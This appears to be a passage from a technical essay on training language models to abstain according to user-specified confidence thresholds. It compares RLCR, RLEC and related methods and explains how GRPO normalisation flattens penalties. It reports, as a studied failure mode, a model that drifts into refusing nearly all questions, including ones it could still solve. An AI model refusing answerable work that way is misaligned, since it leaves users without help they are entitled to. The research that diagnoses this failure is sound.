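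Besides the distribution of thresholds, we have to choose how much each user's payoff should count. In He and colleagues' identity, a user gains less from a right answer as their threshold t rises. If every user instead gained 1, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring, cautious users would have more at stake. Averaging that payoff over evenly spread thresholds gives the Brier-log hybrid, which favours B over A by even more than RLCR does.

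### People who need accuracy

Some users have to act on every answer. For example, an automated system may need a value in every field of a form. The average payoff for such a user is a − t, where a is the accuracy and t is the threshold, so A is better than B by 0.05 at every threshold.

The same is true of people who could hold back but ignore the stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers than to show them to users who disregard low-confidence warnings. A program can do this by hiding any answer whose confidence is below a cutoff, but it must then use the same cutoff for everybody.

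If thresholds are evenly spread, B is better overall when at least 49% of users pay attention to the confidence. Someone who uses it gains 0.180 on average with A and 0.231 with B, while someone who ignores it gains 0.100 with A and 0.050 with B. The calibration weight k can also be interpreted in terms of the share s of users who pay attention, because the reward that ranks policies by their average payoff has k = s/(2 − s). RLCR's k = 1 is right if everybody pays attention, and k = 1/3 is right if half of them do.

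Other users mainly need help with hard questions, perhaps because they can answer the easy ones themselves, but the identity weights all questions equally. In the earlier example of questions competing for capacity, RLCR gave more reward for raising the model's chance of a correct answer on easy questions from 0.90 to 0.95 than for raising it on hard ones from 0.10 to 0.20. For users with evenly spread thresholds, improving the easy questions is the right choice unless the stakes on a hard question are more than about three times those on an easy one.

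The less accurate policy is the wrong choice for anyone who can check answers easily. A programmer with a good set of tests loses only a little time on a wrong answer, so t is close to 0. The improvement on hard questions is then worth twice as much as the one on easy questions. Developers train models on questions with automatic checks, but users who have such checks need the model's confidence least.

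On the other hand, low confidence can help even a user who must act, if they can consult another source. Someone with both policies could ask B first, then ask A whenever B gives a confidence of 0.15. At best, this gives the 77.5% accuracy of the combined policy described earlier, if A is still right 60% of the time on those questions. Starting with A wouldn't work, because A never indicates which answers need a second opinion.

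Mohamadi and colleagues sent each question to their most cautious model and passed it on to the next most cautious whenever a model declined. On mathematics, this reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per question, compared with 88.6% for the model they trained without a penalty.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

We have to choose between A and B only because one policy has to serve every user. If the model were given the user's threshold before it started, it could use the method that suits that threshold. In the example with tools, it could search the web for users with thresholds below 0.25 and write a program for the rest. The average payoff would rise from 0.231 with B alone to 0.241, and the users who need accuracy would get A's 60% accuracy. Comparing RLCR's stated confidence with a threshold afterwards can't produce this gain, because the model has already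 chosen its answer by then.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating such thresholds in test questions, and gave 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as examples. A threshold of 0 restores the plain accuracy objective, so one model could serve both users who want maximum accuracy and users who want caution.

Instructions alone don't seem to be enough to make models decline questions when they should. When Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models how heavily they would penalise mistakes, the models typically declined less than 1% of the questions, even at a penalty of 100. Kalai and colleagues later tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

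### Why training with thresholds first failed

Wu and colleagues' first method put a random threshold in each prompt, but the trained model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that a single model trained on varying penalties responded only weakly to them.

He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO, which divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose six of eight responses to a question are refusals and two are wrong answers. Each wrong answer receives −0.11 at a threshold of 0.1 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. After the division, the refusals have an advantage of about 0.58 and the wrong answers about −1.73 at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group with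 only two different rewards, and a group in which all rewards are equal provides no training signal. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which were rare and became rarer during training.

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of this division when a model refuses nearly everything. If a group of eight responses contains one attempt and seven refusals, the attempt's advantage is about +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Training then encourages any attempt that is right more than 50% of the time, even if the developer intended a threshold of 82%.

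Their analysis also explains how a model can get into that state. If the model starts by answering almost everything, but its average chance of being right is below the threshold, training makes it refuse all questions more often, including ones it would get right. Once it refuses nearly always, it produces few attempts to learn from. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model fades at the same rate, so it doesn't pull the model back. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one experiment stopped answering questions it could still solve.

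### What RLEC changed

Reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets (RLEC), a method from He and colleagues, makes three changes. One is that it still subtracts the group's average reward but no longer divides by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has a larger effect.

That can let questions with high thresholds dominate the training, because the quiz's penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards by (1 − t)^b. At b = 0 the rewards are unchanged, and at b = 1 they equal the user's payoff, which is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The multiplier is the same for every response to a question, so the model should still answer exactly when p is above t.

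The third change is to raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model learns to tell the thresholds apart early and training stays stable later. When He and colleagues kept b at 0, the refusal rate fluctuated sharply, and when they kept it at 1, the model hardly learned to distinguish the thresholds.

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 30,000 questions, half mathematics and half HotpotQA, with a threshold of 0 for a tenth of the prompts. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, refusals rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions, averaged over eight tests, rose from about 68% to 81%. Wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from 55% to 41%.

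The next table shows accuracy when the models must answer every question, which for RLEC means a threshold of 0. It also gives the average payoff for users with thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

| | Correctness alone | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters: accuracy | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion parameters: average payoff | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters: accuracy | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
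| 30 billion parameters: average payoff | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

RLEC and RLCR both stay close to the accuracy of correctness-only training, and each gives users a higher payoff than the other at one model size. With one training run per method, the differences between them could be due to chance. RLEC offers finer control over when the model refuses: its refusals on AIME problems rose fairly smoothly as the threshold went up in steps of 0.01, while the RLCR model only stated confidences in steps of 0.1.

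However, setting a threshold doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy. A user who asks for 90% accuracy gets about 81% from the smaller model on average. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests obscure facts, the smaller model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, and users would have done better to ignore its answers.

### Other ways to serve different users

A similar experiment had less success. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with thresholds in the prompt, bounded penalties and no division by the standard deviation. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold.

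Their reward is RLEC's with b fixed at 1, which also failed for He and colleagues. A right answer then always earns 1 more than a wrong one, so a group without refusals carries no information about the threshold. They also trained on only 504 questions, so their result is weak evidence against RLEC's full method.

Che and colleagues recommend training the model with a joint reward based on a proper scoring rule, and applying a threshold only when people use the model. This avoids the collapse into refusing everything, but such a reward can be higher for B than for A unless the developer trains the answer and the confidence separately. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains confidence for one chosen error tolerance. It compares answers across many questions, finds the cutoff that meets the tolerance, and rewards confidences that let the model answer as many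 questions as possible.

Terven and colleagues had better results when they left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which ones to show. On TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's evaluation of its own answers, showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. A user with a threshold of 0 could still see every answer, with the original model's accuracy. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector again did better than the filter on average, but its users would have been slightly better off with no answers.
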